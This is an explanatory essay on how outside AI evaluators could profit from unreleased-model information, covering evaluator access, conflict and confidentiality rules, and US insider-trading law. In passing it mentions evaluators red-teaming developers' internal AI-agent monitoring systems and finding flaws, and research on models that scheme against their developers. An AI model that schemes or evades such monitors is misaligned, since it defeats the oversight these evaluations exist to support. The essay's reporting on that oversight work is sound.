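# How third-party AI evaluators may use what they learn about unreleased models

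## What outside evaluators learn and how it can be turned to private gain

Third-party AI evaluators are people and organisations outside an AI developer that test its models or review its claims about safety. They work with the companies that build the most capable systems, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Through this work they learn nonpublic capability information, meaning unpublished facts about what a developer's models can do, how the developer made them and when it will release them. These facts would be useful to investors deciding whether to buy shares, founders choosing a product and rival developers. How far evaluators may profit from them became a pressing question in autumn 2026, when developers began to bring evaluators inside their companies.

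### The evaluators and their access

The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. METR runs on donations and has taken no funding from AI companies, though they give it large amounts of free model use. Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning models that covertly work against their developers. SecureBio works on biological risks, and Goodfire on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Accenture, a listed consulting firm, entered the field in September 2026 through Faculty, its AI business. The British government tests models through the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US government through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nonprofit researchers, consultants and civil servants may therefore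 test the same model while answering to different employers.

Until recently, most outside evaluators had only brief access to a finished model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends queries and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole system and includes the ability to retrain it. The length of access matters as much as the level, and in 2025 Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with such limited access learns what the model can do but not much about how it was built.

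That changed over about a year. METR's *Updates*, a running list of the organisation's work, describes a staff member spending three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, in a project published in March 2026. It also lists a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research and published in October. The argument for going further was that testing at the end comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release.

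In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk directly to staff. In October the company began giving a METR team this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members also got company equipment and workspace. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the research lab Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. They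 still give more access than was usual in 2025. Depending on the assessment, evaluators may see source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and records from monitoring systems. Apollo is sending six people for four months.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest public account of what an evaluator gets to see comes from METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and took no payment.

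For somebody hoping to profit, records about an unreleased model might well be worth more than a session with it. METR's own list of the data it received, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes metrics on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and on reinforcement learning (later training by reward), the computing power that went into each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts of how a future model would measure up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds the dates on which models became available to most Anthropic employees. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not get to. It worked from records and conversations, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) rightly lists this among the study's limits.

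METR also read a private version of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. The public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just under twofold and said the true figure could plausibly be above twofold. METR itself concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) calls most informative, but the people who did the work still know it. Not all METR staff do. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who wrote about the findings the day after publication, had not seen the unredacted version.

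### Five kinds of information

Evaluators learn five kinds of information, which differ in who would want them and how long they stay valuable. The buyers in this table are the people who could act on the information. The time spans are rough judgments, since no open market sets a price.

| What the evaluator learns | Who would pay | When the value runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability results | Investors in the developer, its suppliers and its rivals; founders choosing a product; people betting on test scores | When the scores or the model come out, usually weeks to months |
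| Release timing | People betting on launch dates; rivals planning their own launches; short-term traders | On the day of the announcement |
| Training methods and compute | Rival developers above all; investors in chips and data centres | When rivals work it out for themselves, perhaps months to years |
| Safety failures | Investors betting on a fall in the share price; competitors' sales staff; attackers | At disclosure for investors, at the repair for attackers |
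| The evaluator's unpublished verdict | Investors and bettors | The minute it appears |

Capability results from inside a lab can change someone's view of the whole industry. Mowshowitz points out that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. Results from Anthropic's internal models ruled this out, and those from the newest model helped raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. Anyone who had those scores in September was better informed about AI companies than the market was. If a developer never releases a model, its scores may never become public, in which case they lose value only as later models overtake it.

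Evaluators can infer roughly when a model will be released from the timing of their own work. If a developer usually hands over the final version a few days before launch, an evaluator booked to test that version knows that a launch is near, even if nobody mentions a date.

The best evidence that training methods are valuable is how their owners protect them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and the company described its redactions to METR as removing material that could speed up other developers. Evaluators can also pass on this kind of knowledge without sharing documents. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to another. For example, an evaluator who has learned which of two approaches failed at one lab will find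 it hard to forget that at the next.

METR and Redwood found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, as it stood up to 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production. A flaw is no longer useful to an attacker once it is patched, but knowledge of these flaws could have remained useful to an investor until METR published on 22 October.

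Unlike the other information an evaluator holds, its verdict is something it produces itself. In early November 2026 Anthropic stated in its S-1, the registration document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. METR published its findings the same week. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read them as showing that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that a separate early-warning threshold had been passed by July. Anyone who knew METR's conclusions a few days early therefore had information that bore directly on a statement to prospective shareholders.

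Evaluators have some control over how long that window lasts, and people at the developer also have the knowledge during it. For its earlier study of several developers, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR sent the companies a near-final draft a week before the planned publication date.

### Four routes to gain

The most obvious route is trading securities. An evaluator might buy or sell shares in the developer, if they are available, or in a listed company whose fortunes depend on it, such as a chipmaker, a cloud provider or a competitor. A more direct bet is possible on prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as a company releasing a model before the end of the month.

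Founding or advising a company is a slower way to profit. Somebody who has seen the next generation of models knows which products it will make pointless and which it will make possible, and can build accordingly or sell the advice to an investment fund. Evaluation organisations can also be in this position. Apollo offers a monitoring product, Watcher, and its staff are about to study how well OpenAI's safeguards detect misbehaviour. Goodfire is using its own commercial platform in its work at OpenAI. According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down. None of this is improper in itself, but what such a firm learns on an assignment could be useful to its own business soon afterwards.

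The last route to private gain is a job with a rival developer. The salary already reflects what the evaluator knows, so they can profit without selling a secret or even intending to.

These are opportunities, and nothing in METR's account suggests that anybody took one. Each route suits a different kind of information. Trades and bets need facts that will soon become public, since they make a profit when everybody else finds out, and they leave a timestamped record. A new company or job can draw for years on training methods that never become public, and may leave no record beyond an entry on a CV. A trading ban that ends when the report comes out would therefore prevent most of the trading and betting, but would do little to stop evaluators from using training methods in later work.

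### Conflict of interest and misuse of information

People often confuse conflicts of interest with misuse of information, but the rules depend almost entirely on the distinction. A conflict of interest is a private interest that could bias the evaluator's judgment and so damage the evaluation. Misuse of information is the use of what the evaluator learned for private gain, which can happen even after an honest evaluation.

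Most public criticism of evaluators concerns conflicts of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture for evaluation work, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic itself says that pooled or government money would be better. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) criticizes METR because its staff have friends among lab employees and some of them work at the same research centre. It argues that an accountant with such ties, which METR had itself disclosed, would have to step aside. METR has also said that its need for good relations with companies affected some of its judgment calls, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. During the Anthropic study, one member of the team discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR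 disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

Friendships at the lab, job offers and shares could all bias an evaluator's report without anyone exploiting a secret. An evaluator with none of these ties could test a model carefully and write an accurate report, but buy stock in the developer's main supplier before the report appears. The trade wouldn't affect the quality of the report, but the evaluator would profit from the developer's confidential information, and whoever sold the stock would have accepted too low a price.

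Bias and misuse of information have different remedies. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which removes one source of bias but does not stop them from buying shares in a supplier or a competitor. Disclosure helps readers discount a biased judgment, as with METR's job offer, but does very little about a profit already made. Each problem can also make the other worse. For example, an evaluator who bets on a bad result halfway through the work has misused information and then has a reason to find that result.

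### Keeping a secret and not using it

A duty of confidentiality forbids an evaluator from telling others what she learns, while a duty of non-use forbids her from exploiting it for private gain, even if she tells nobody. Suppose contracts that pay $1 if a developer releases its next model by Friday are selling at 30 cents, and an evaluator knows that the launch is on Thursday. She tells nobody, spends $3,000 on 10,000 contracts and collects $10,000. She has kept the secret but broken the duty of non-use. If she had instead mentioned the date to a friend and neither of them had bet, she would have broken only the duty of confidentiality.

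Most of the familiar protections guard against disclosure. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and reading rooms on the developer's premises. Evaluators also have to keep outsiders from getting in. METR (2026) reported that attackers probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. A non-disclosure agreement may also forbid using the information, depending on its wording. The technical measures cannot prevent such use, because the evaluator placing the bet had permission to see the launch date and did not need to take anything out of the building.

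## What evaluators' contracts and policies say now

Technical controls cannot prevent such a bet, so any limit has to come from a rule. Evaluators currently work under contracts with developers, their own organisations' policies and, in some cases, a shared standard called AEF-1. The public terms cover confidentiality in great detail and bias in some detail, but barely address private gain.

### Where the rules come from

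Developers set some of the rules in their contracts and have described a few of the terms in public. Evaluators have written other rules themselves. In February 2026, METR published an account of its confidentiality measures, with excerpts from the underlying policy. On its website, METR also links to a separate conflict-of-interest policy and sums up its position as a commitment to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) contains four rules from a longer internal policy.

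AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations that METR helped to launch, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Evaluators largely developed the standard themselves. SecureBio co-developed it, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists it among the projects to which METR staff contributed. It includes a checklist about the evaluator's access, independence and conflicts, which METR completed for its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026.

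In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum issued a shorter and in places stricter set of demands for embedded evaluators in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter is not binding, but its signatories want someone to codify and enforce conditions like these.

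In late November Joe Bak-Coleman published an essay about the Forum's ties to the AI industry, which he traced through billionaires' foundations and staff who move between the Forum and the industry. People involved in the project replied by pointing him to AEF-1. On 3 December Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argued that the standard is full of loopholes that scientific journals closed long ago. His objections are about bias, but they also bear on private gain, because an evaluator's shares, job prospects and owners affect who could profit from what she learns.

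### Keeping secrets

METR's confidentiality policy sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. The strictest rules cover unreleased models. Only the researchers working on an evaluation may know what the model can do, when METR will test it or which developer made it. They call the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everybody in the conversation knows which model it is. Nobody else at METR can query the model or read its answers, and each evaluation gets its own secret copy of the testing code.

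METR trains new employees one-to-one, with a colleague trying to get secrets out of them. It also keeps a log of slips and near misses and holds a review after each. Its policy warns of leaks that are easy to overlook, such as a revealing name in a calendar entry that then appears on the display outside a meeting room. The policy also warns that truthful denials can reveal information. If an employee tells a journalist that METR has no access to four developers' new models and then declines to comment on a fifth, the journalist can infer that METR has access to the fifth developer's model.

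Staff may comment on developers only from public information. They can point out that one company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or that METR found one model more capable than another. They should avoid saying that no lab has a model close to a certain ability, because only someone who had seen the labs' unreleased models could know that.

METR says these measures mainly protect against leaks, in conversation and through its computer systems, and that limiting who knows what also reduces the threat from insiders. The second effect matters more for preventing private gain. Siloing may cut the number of people who could trade on an unreleased model's scores from the whole staff to a handful, but it doesn't restrict what those people do with their own money.

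The contracts with developers also focus on what reaches the public. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that, under METR's earlier terms, Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the October agreement for embedded evaluators removed the veto. Anthropic kept the right to remove information from a report before publication. For its November study, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had used this right and whether any findings depended significantly on the removed material.

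Evaluators have tried to limit such powers. SecureBio shows its reports to developers in advance so they can point out confidential business information, but does not let them hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for narrower non-disclosure agreements. It would also limit the time for redactions and allow them only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.

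When Anthropic redacts a finding, the people who saw it keep their advantage for as long as it stays secret, and these rules do not address this. For example, if a duty not to use findings had ended on publication day, it would have expired while the November redactions still kept most of the key evidence secret.

### Shares

Anthropic's independence condition says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Apollo Research requires anyone it considers to have a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation to recuse themselves from that evaluation. AEF-1 relies more on disclosure. Section 2.4 requires evaluators to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including equity stakes.

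Anthropic's condition and Apollo's rule both cover only the company under evaluation. Suppose an Apollo researcher is working on a project inside OpenAI and owns shares in a chipmaker that supplies it. On a plain reading of the published rule, she can stay on the project because her financial interest is in the chipmaker, not OpenAI. Yet she could use what she learns about OpenAI's plans for computing power to decide whether to buy more shares.

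Recusal is also a poor remedy for misuse of information, because an evaluator taken off the work still knows what she learned. If she first bought shares in the developer in the sixth week of an assignment, Apollo's rule would remove her, but she would keep the shares and her inside knowledge. This was a minor worry while the leading AI developers were private and few outsiders could buy their stock, but once a developer lists its shares, anybody with a brokerage account can buy them.

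Bak-Coleman also sees a gap in AEF-1's checklist concerning relatives, and gives a hypothetical example. A brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. He then evaluates his sister's company while she offers him a job there at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the checklist would catch any of this.

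A sibling's shares are a realistic problem, even though the story is exaggerated. They matter even more for private gain than for bias, because an evaluator who wants to profit from a secret undetected has an obvious reason to trade through a relative's account. A rule that covers only the evaluator's own holdings would miss that trade.

### Jobs before, during and after an evaluation

AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman objects to the word "simultaneously". An evaluator could have left the developer last month, have just finished consulting for it, or have a job offer from it, and the correct answer would still be no. Scientific journals usually look back further. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, counts competing interests from the 48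 months before an author submits a paper.

A METR researcher discussed a job with Anthropic while helping to evaluate it. METR answered no to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, which was correct as the question was worded. The case shows a gap in the checklist, but METR disclosed the talks in the same report, so its readers still learned of the conflict. Section 2.4 arguably required that disclosure, because its general duty to disclose relevant conflicts is broader than the checklist's questions. Under that duty, though, each evaluator decides which conflicts are relevant, so a less scrupulous organisation could have answered no and disclosed nothing more.

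Two other examples concern past work, and the objection is stronger here. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among other developers. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's AEF-1 checklist does not include Cunningham's recent employment at OpenAI. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI being used to persuade people, and later co-wrote a mental health study by Transluce that tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model whose safety documentation lists him as a contributor. Both men's earlier work is on the public record, and neither example suggests that anybody acted improperly. Still, readers of an evaluation should not have to look up its authors' careers, and adding a question about past work to the checklist would make that unnecessary.

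None of these rules limits which jobs an evaluator may take after an assignment, even for a fixed cooling-off period. They would not have prevented the METR researcher from accepting Anthropic's offer, or joining a competitor instead, the day after the report appeared. A look-back rule like that of *PNAS* would tell readers of the researcher's next evaluation where the researcher used to work, but it would not protect a company whose secrets the researcher takes to a new employer.

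### Owners, investors and donors

An evaluation organisation can have its own interests, separate from those of its staff. Section 2.2 of AEF-1 prohibits a developer from exercising organisational or financial control over an organisation that evaluates it. Bak-Coleman points out that this leaves the developer's competitors free to do so. Section 2.2 would allow OpenAI to control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic, or vice versa, although section 2.4 would require the evaluator to disclose any equity stake.

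Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which is now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and if it still has its stake, a competitor of OpenAI owns part of a firm that is studying OpenAI from the inside. The public announcements establish the investment and Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI, but they do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require disclosure of a continuing stake.

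This is at least as much a problem of information as of the bias Bak-Coleman describes. Investors in a young company often receive regular reports on its business, and some get a seat on its board. There is no evidence that Anthropic has learned anything about OpenAI in this way. A contract could forbid Goodfire to tell its shareholders what it learns at OpenAI, but section 2.2 does not.

In medicine, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a tie to a company as relevant if the company's product competes with one that a guideline discusses. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations concerned. This protects the recommendations from bias, but a similar rule would do less to protect an AI developer's confidential information, because the person with the tie would still hear everything.

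The Forum's letter goes further than AEF-1. It opposes ownership or governance of embedded evaluators by any frontier AI company, including competitors. A small stake of the kind early investors usually get would probably count as neither ownership nor governance. Apollo Research refuses investments and miscellaneous grants from any organisation that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so a developer could become a shareholder only if Apollo neither evaluated it nor expected to. This rule became more important in January 2026, when Apollo announced that it would leave the charity that had sponsored it and become a public benefit corporation, a type of company that has a stated social purpose but can sell shares.

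Payment terms vary more among evaluators. METR takes no money from AI companies, Apollo generally asks for a fair market price, and SecureBio asks some for-profit clients to cover its costs. Apollo and SecureBio both refuse fees that depend on the result. The letter also says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers. Accenture would struggle to meet that condition because it is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. But it might well satisfy Anthropic's own test, since a consulting firm that large can do a lot of business with one supplier without depending on it.

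Nonprofit evaluators depend on donors, and Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 allows those donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR names many of its supporters, including individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but doesn't list which AI shares they own. It accepts no donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. A donor's investments mainly create a risk of bias. They create a risk of misuse only if someone at the evaluator passes the donor information, which a confidentiality policy already forbids.

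Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop developers from using future access to influence current evaluations. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. The Forum's letter addresses part of this problem by calling for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report, but it does not oblige a developer to invite the same evaluator again.

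### Trading and other private use

One item in the published evaluator policies comes close to a ban on trading. METR warns its staff against forecasting on public prediction markets about topics on which they may have inside knowledge. The warning appears in a list of easy ways to reveal a secret by accident, alongside thin walls and calendar entries, and METR's stated concern is that other people would learn something from a forecast by one of its researchers. The warning still discourages bets on launch dates, but the same reasoning would not cover an anonymous purchase of a chipmaker's shares, which would reveal nothing because nobody could trace it to METR.

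Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has a short ban on private use. Its staff, like evaluators, learn things from the organisations they deal with. It forbids all team members to trade in companies on a restricted list, or to trade on material nonpublic information, meaning unpublished information that a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to buy or sell. Its personal investment policy covers individual stocks and bets on prediction markets, but not index funds or mutual funds.

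The restricted list bans any trade in the companies on it, so nobody has to prove what an employee knew. The general ban covers companies that nobody thought to list. For evaluators, a list could include the chipmakers, cloud providers and competitors that Anthropic's equity condition leaves out. Coefficient Giving already has such a rule even though it only funds other organisations, and an evaluator with six people inside a developer has at least as much reason to want one.

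METR's full conflict policy, Apollo's internal one and the contracts with developers may well go further than the summaries. A non-disclosure agreement that lets the recipient use information only for the evaluation would forbid private use, and insider-trading law may add a penalty. But a rule that appears only in a private contract does little to reassure investors on the other side of a trade, or competitors whose secrets the next evaluation may involve, because they cannot tell whether it exists.

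### What governments require

European and American rules deal mainly with whether developers get an outside assessment. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories undertake to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches and finds no suitable evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on a workshop held by its AI Office, covers what "qualified" and "independent" should mean in practice.

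In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. More rules may follow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans.

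An auditor who is legally required to be independent can still misuse what she learns for private gain. The Illinois audits will give more people inside knowledge, and legislators and evaluators have until 2028 to decide what those people may do with it.

### The five restrictions compared

The table covers the rules that evaluators and developers have set for themselves. "Silent" means the published text has no such rule. A dash means the provisions described above have no such rule, but the rest of the policy, standard or contract they come from may have one.

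| Document | Disclosure to others | Holdings | Trading | Later employment | Private use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, confidentiality measures | Six levels, codenames, silos | — | Warning about prediction markets only | — | — |
| METR, conflict-of-interest summary | — | General duty to reduce or disclose conflicts | — | — | — |
| Apollo, published norms | Access for as few people as practical; redaction | Recusal for a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation | Silent | Silent | Silent |
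| SecureBio, principles | Withholds hazardous information and protected intellectual property | General duty to disclose conflicts | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Anthropic, terms for evaluators | Right to redact non-public information | No equity in the company under evaluation | — | — | — |
| AEF-1 | Protection of sensitive information | Disclosure of equity stakes | — | Asks only about jobs held during the evaluation | — |
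| AI Evaluator Forum, open letter | Seeks narrower non-disclosure agreements and limits on redaction | No ownership of evaluators by frontier developers; no rule for individuals | Silent | Silent | Silent |

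## How insider-trading law applies to an evaluator who buys shares

Insider-trading law covers only one route to private gain, trading in securities. No US statute defines the offence. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbids deception in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the market, added Rule 10b-5, a general ban on securities fraud. Neither text mentions insider trading. Manabat's *Artificial Insider* explains that the SEC and the courts developed the prohibition from fiduciary duty, the obligation of someone in a position of trust to put another's interests first.

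A trader breaks US insider-trading law only if she deceived someone to whom she owed a duty, the information was material and nonpublic, and she was aware of it when she traded. For an evaluator, the duty is the most uncertain of these requirements.

### Which AI shares an evaluator can buy

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the company sold them at $83, they opened at $111.50, and by mid-afternoon they were at around $95. Investors evidently disagreed a great deal about what the company was worth, which made inside knowledge especially valuable. METR staff who had seen the evidence Anthropic redacted from their November report had information about the company that its new shareholders lacked.

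Underwriters typically require directors and officers to hold their shares for a lock-up period after an initial public offering. Open Casebook's *Insider Trading* describes lock-ups as a way to prevent misuse of inside information, but they don't stop an outside evaluator from buying shares.

Section 10(b) applies to OpenAI's shares even though the company is still private. The statute covers securities registered on an exchange and "any security not so registered", so an evaluator who buys OpenAI stock from a former employee is subject to the same ban on fraud as one who buys listed shares in Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent. OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a listing in June 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company expected to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson (2026) in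 *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

### The duty to shareholders

Under the classical theory of insider trading, an insider commits fraud when she trades her own company's shares on material nonpublic information, because she owes its shareholders a duty of trust. Directors, officers and employees are insiders. An outside evaluator is not, but the U.S. Supreme Court said in footnote 14 of *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983) that some outsiders can take on the same duty, such as underwriters, accountants, lawyers and consultants working for the company. Lawyers call them temporary insiders. An outsider takes on the duty only if she entered a special confidential relationship in the conduct of the company's business, received the information solely for corporate purposes, and is expected by the company to keep it secret.

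Accenture, as a paid consultant, fits this description well. METR is a harder case because it worked unpaid and wanted the information partly to inform the public, which is not really a corporate purpose. In footnote 22, the Court discussed an investment bank that had received a takeover target's secrets in confidence during arm's-length negotiations. The complaint alleged that the bank later used those secrets to trade the target's shares. An appeals court found no basis for liability because the bank was not a fiduciary.

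An independent evaluator could argue that it also dealt with the developer at arm's length. That argument might well fail for an embedded evaluator, who uses a desk and laptop supplied by the developer and looks much more like a consultant than a negotiating party. Still, an awkward consequence of the theory is that more independent evaluators are harder to treat as temporary insiders.

The classical theory also covers only the company's own securities. It could prohibit a temporary insider at Anthropic from buying Anthropic shares, but not a chipmaker's.

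### The duty to the source of the information

The misappropriation theory fills much of this gap. Under it, a person commits fraud by trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to whoever entrusted her with it, even if she owes no duty to the other party to the trade. The U.S. Supreme Court established the theory in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997).

In 1988 the British company Grand Metropolitan hired a Minneapolis law firm to help with a planned bid for the food company Pillsbury. James O'Hagan, a partner at the firm, did no work on the bid, but he bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million when the bid became public. He was not a Pillsbury insider and owed its shareholders no duty. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he could still be guilty of fraud because he had secretly used his firm's and its client's information for his own profit, which the Court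 compared to embezzlement.

An evaluator's employee is in much the same position as O'Hagan. Her organisation corresponds to his law firm, and the developer corresponds to the firm's client. She owes her employer loyalty whether or not that employer, such as METR or Apollo, counts as a temporary insider of the developer. The misappropriation theory can also apply to a colleague outside the project who learns the test results at the office, since O'Hagan had not worked on the client's bid either.

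However, the offence under this theory consists of deceiving the source of the information, so "full disclosure forecloses liability", in the words of the *O'Hagan* syllabus. A trader who owes duties to two parties has to tell both that she plans to trade, so an evaluator who told METR but not Anthropic would still be deceiving Anthropic. If she told both, she could trade without committing fraud under this theory, even if both objected. They could dismiss her, sue her for breach of contract or ask a court to stop her, but the SEC would need another basis for a case.

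In 2000 the SEC tried to settle which relationships create the necessary duty of trust or confidence. Its Rule 10b5-2 lists three situations that do so in misappropriation cases. In the first, a person agrees to keep information in confidence. In the second, two people have a history of sharing confidences, so the recipient should know that the other expects secrecy. In the third, the information comes from a spouse, parent, child or sibling, unless the recipient can show that there was no such expectation. Almost every evaluator who sees an unreleased model has signed a confidentiality agreement, which would seem to establish the duty under the first situation.

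### Why a promise of secrecy may not be enough

A case against the entrepreneur Mark Cuban put that in doubt. In 2004 Cuban was the largest shareholder of Mamma.com, a Canadian search engine company. Its chief executive called him and, after Cuban agreed to keep the conversation confidential, told him the company was about to sell new shares privately to investors. Cuban sold his entire 6.3% stake before the announcement. This avoided more than $750,000 in losses, according to Quimbee's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Cuban*.

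In 2009, a federal court in Texas dismissed the SEC's insider-trading complaint against Mark Cuban. According to WilmerHale's *Cuban Insider Trading Decision Will Refine Use of Confidentiality Agreements*, the court held that a promise to keep information secret does not, by itself, create a duty not to use it. Without a fiduciary or similar relationship, a confidentiality agreement can support a misappropriation charge only if it explicitly or implicitly imposes a duty not to trade on the information or otherwise use it.

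The SEC appealed, arguing that under Rule 10b5-2, an agreement to keep information confidential makes undisclosed trading on it deceptive (Hamilton, 2010, *SEC Fifth Circuit Brief in Insider Trading Case*). The Fifth Circuit (2010) revived the case and sent it back for the parties to gather evidence. It did not decide whether the SEC's rule was valid, as the legal journal CCBJ noted. A jury cleared Cuban in 2013, so the question never returned to the appeals court.

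The SEC's position has probably weakened since then. Its brief relied on *Chevron* deference, the doctrine that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and the Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in 2024. The SEC could still argue that Congress expressly authorized it to make rules under section 10(b), but it would have to persuade a court that the rule fits the statute.

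This uncertainty matters much more for freelancers and the evaluation organisation itself than for the organisation's employees, who owe a duty to their employer regardless of what the developer's agreement says. If a nonprofit evaluator promised only to keep the information secret and then used it to invest its reserves, it might not have committed insider trading under the Texas court's reasoning. A clause allowing the evaluator to use the information only for the evaluation would remove most of the doubt.

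Lying to get access could create liability even without such a clause. *Erosion of the Fiduciary Duty Requirement in Insider Trading Actions* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010) describes a case about a computer hacker named Dorozhko, in which a New York appeals court extended liability to outsiders who obtain confidential information through an "affirmative misrepresentation". An evaluator who got onto a project by falsely assuring the developer that she would not trade might fall within that rule.

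### Who owns an evaluator's verdict

An evaluator's unpublished verdict is harder to classify than a developer's test scores, because the evaluator produces it. The closest precedent is *Carpenter v. United States* (1987). R. Foster Winans, who co-wrote a stock column in the *Wall Street Journal*, told brokers what upcoming columns would say, and they traded before publication. The columns contained no confidential information from the companies they discussed. The U.S. Supreme Court split four to four on the securities charges but unanimously upheld the convictions for mail and wire fraud, because the timing and contents of an unpublished column were the newspaper's property. The Court cited *Carpenter* in *O'Hagan* when it described confidential information as property that a company has the exclusive right to use.

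A draft METR report resembles one of those columns. A METR employee who sold Anthropic shares the day before a critical report came out would be exploiting METR's information, even if METR had tested only public models.

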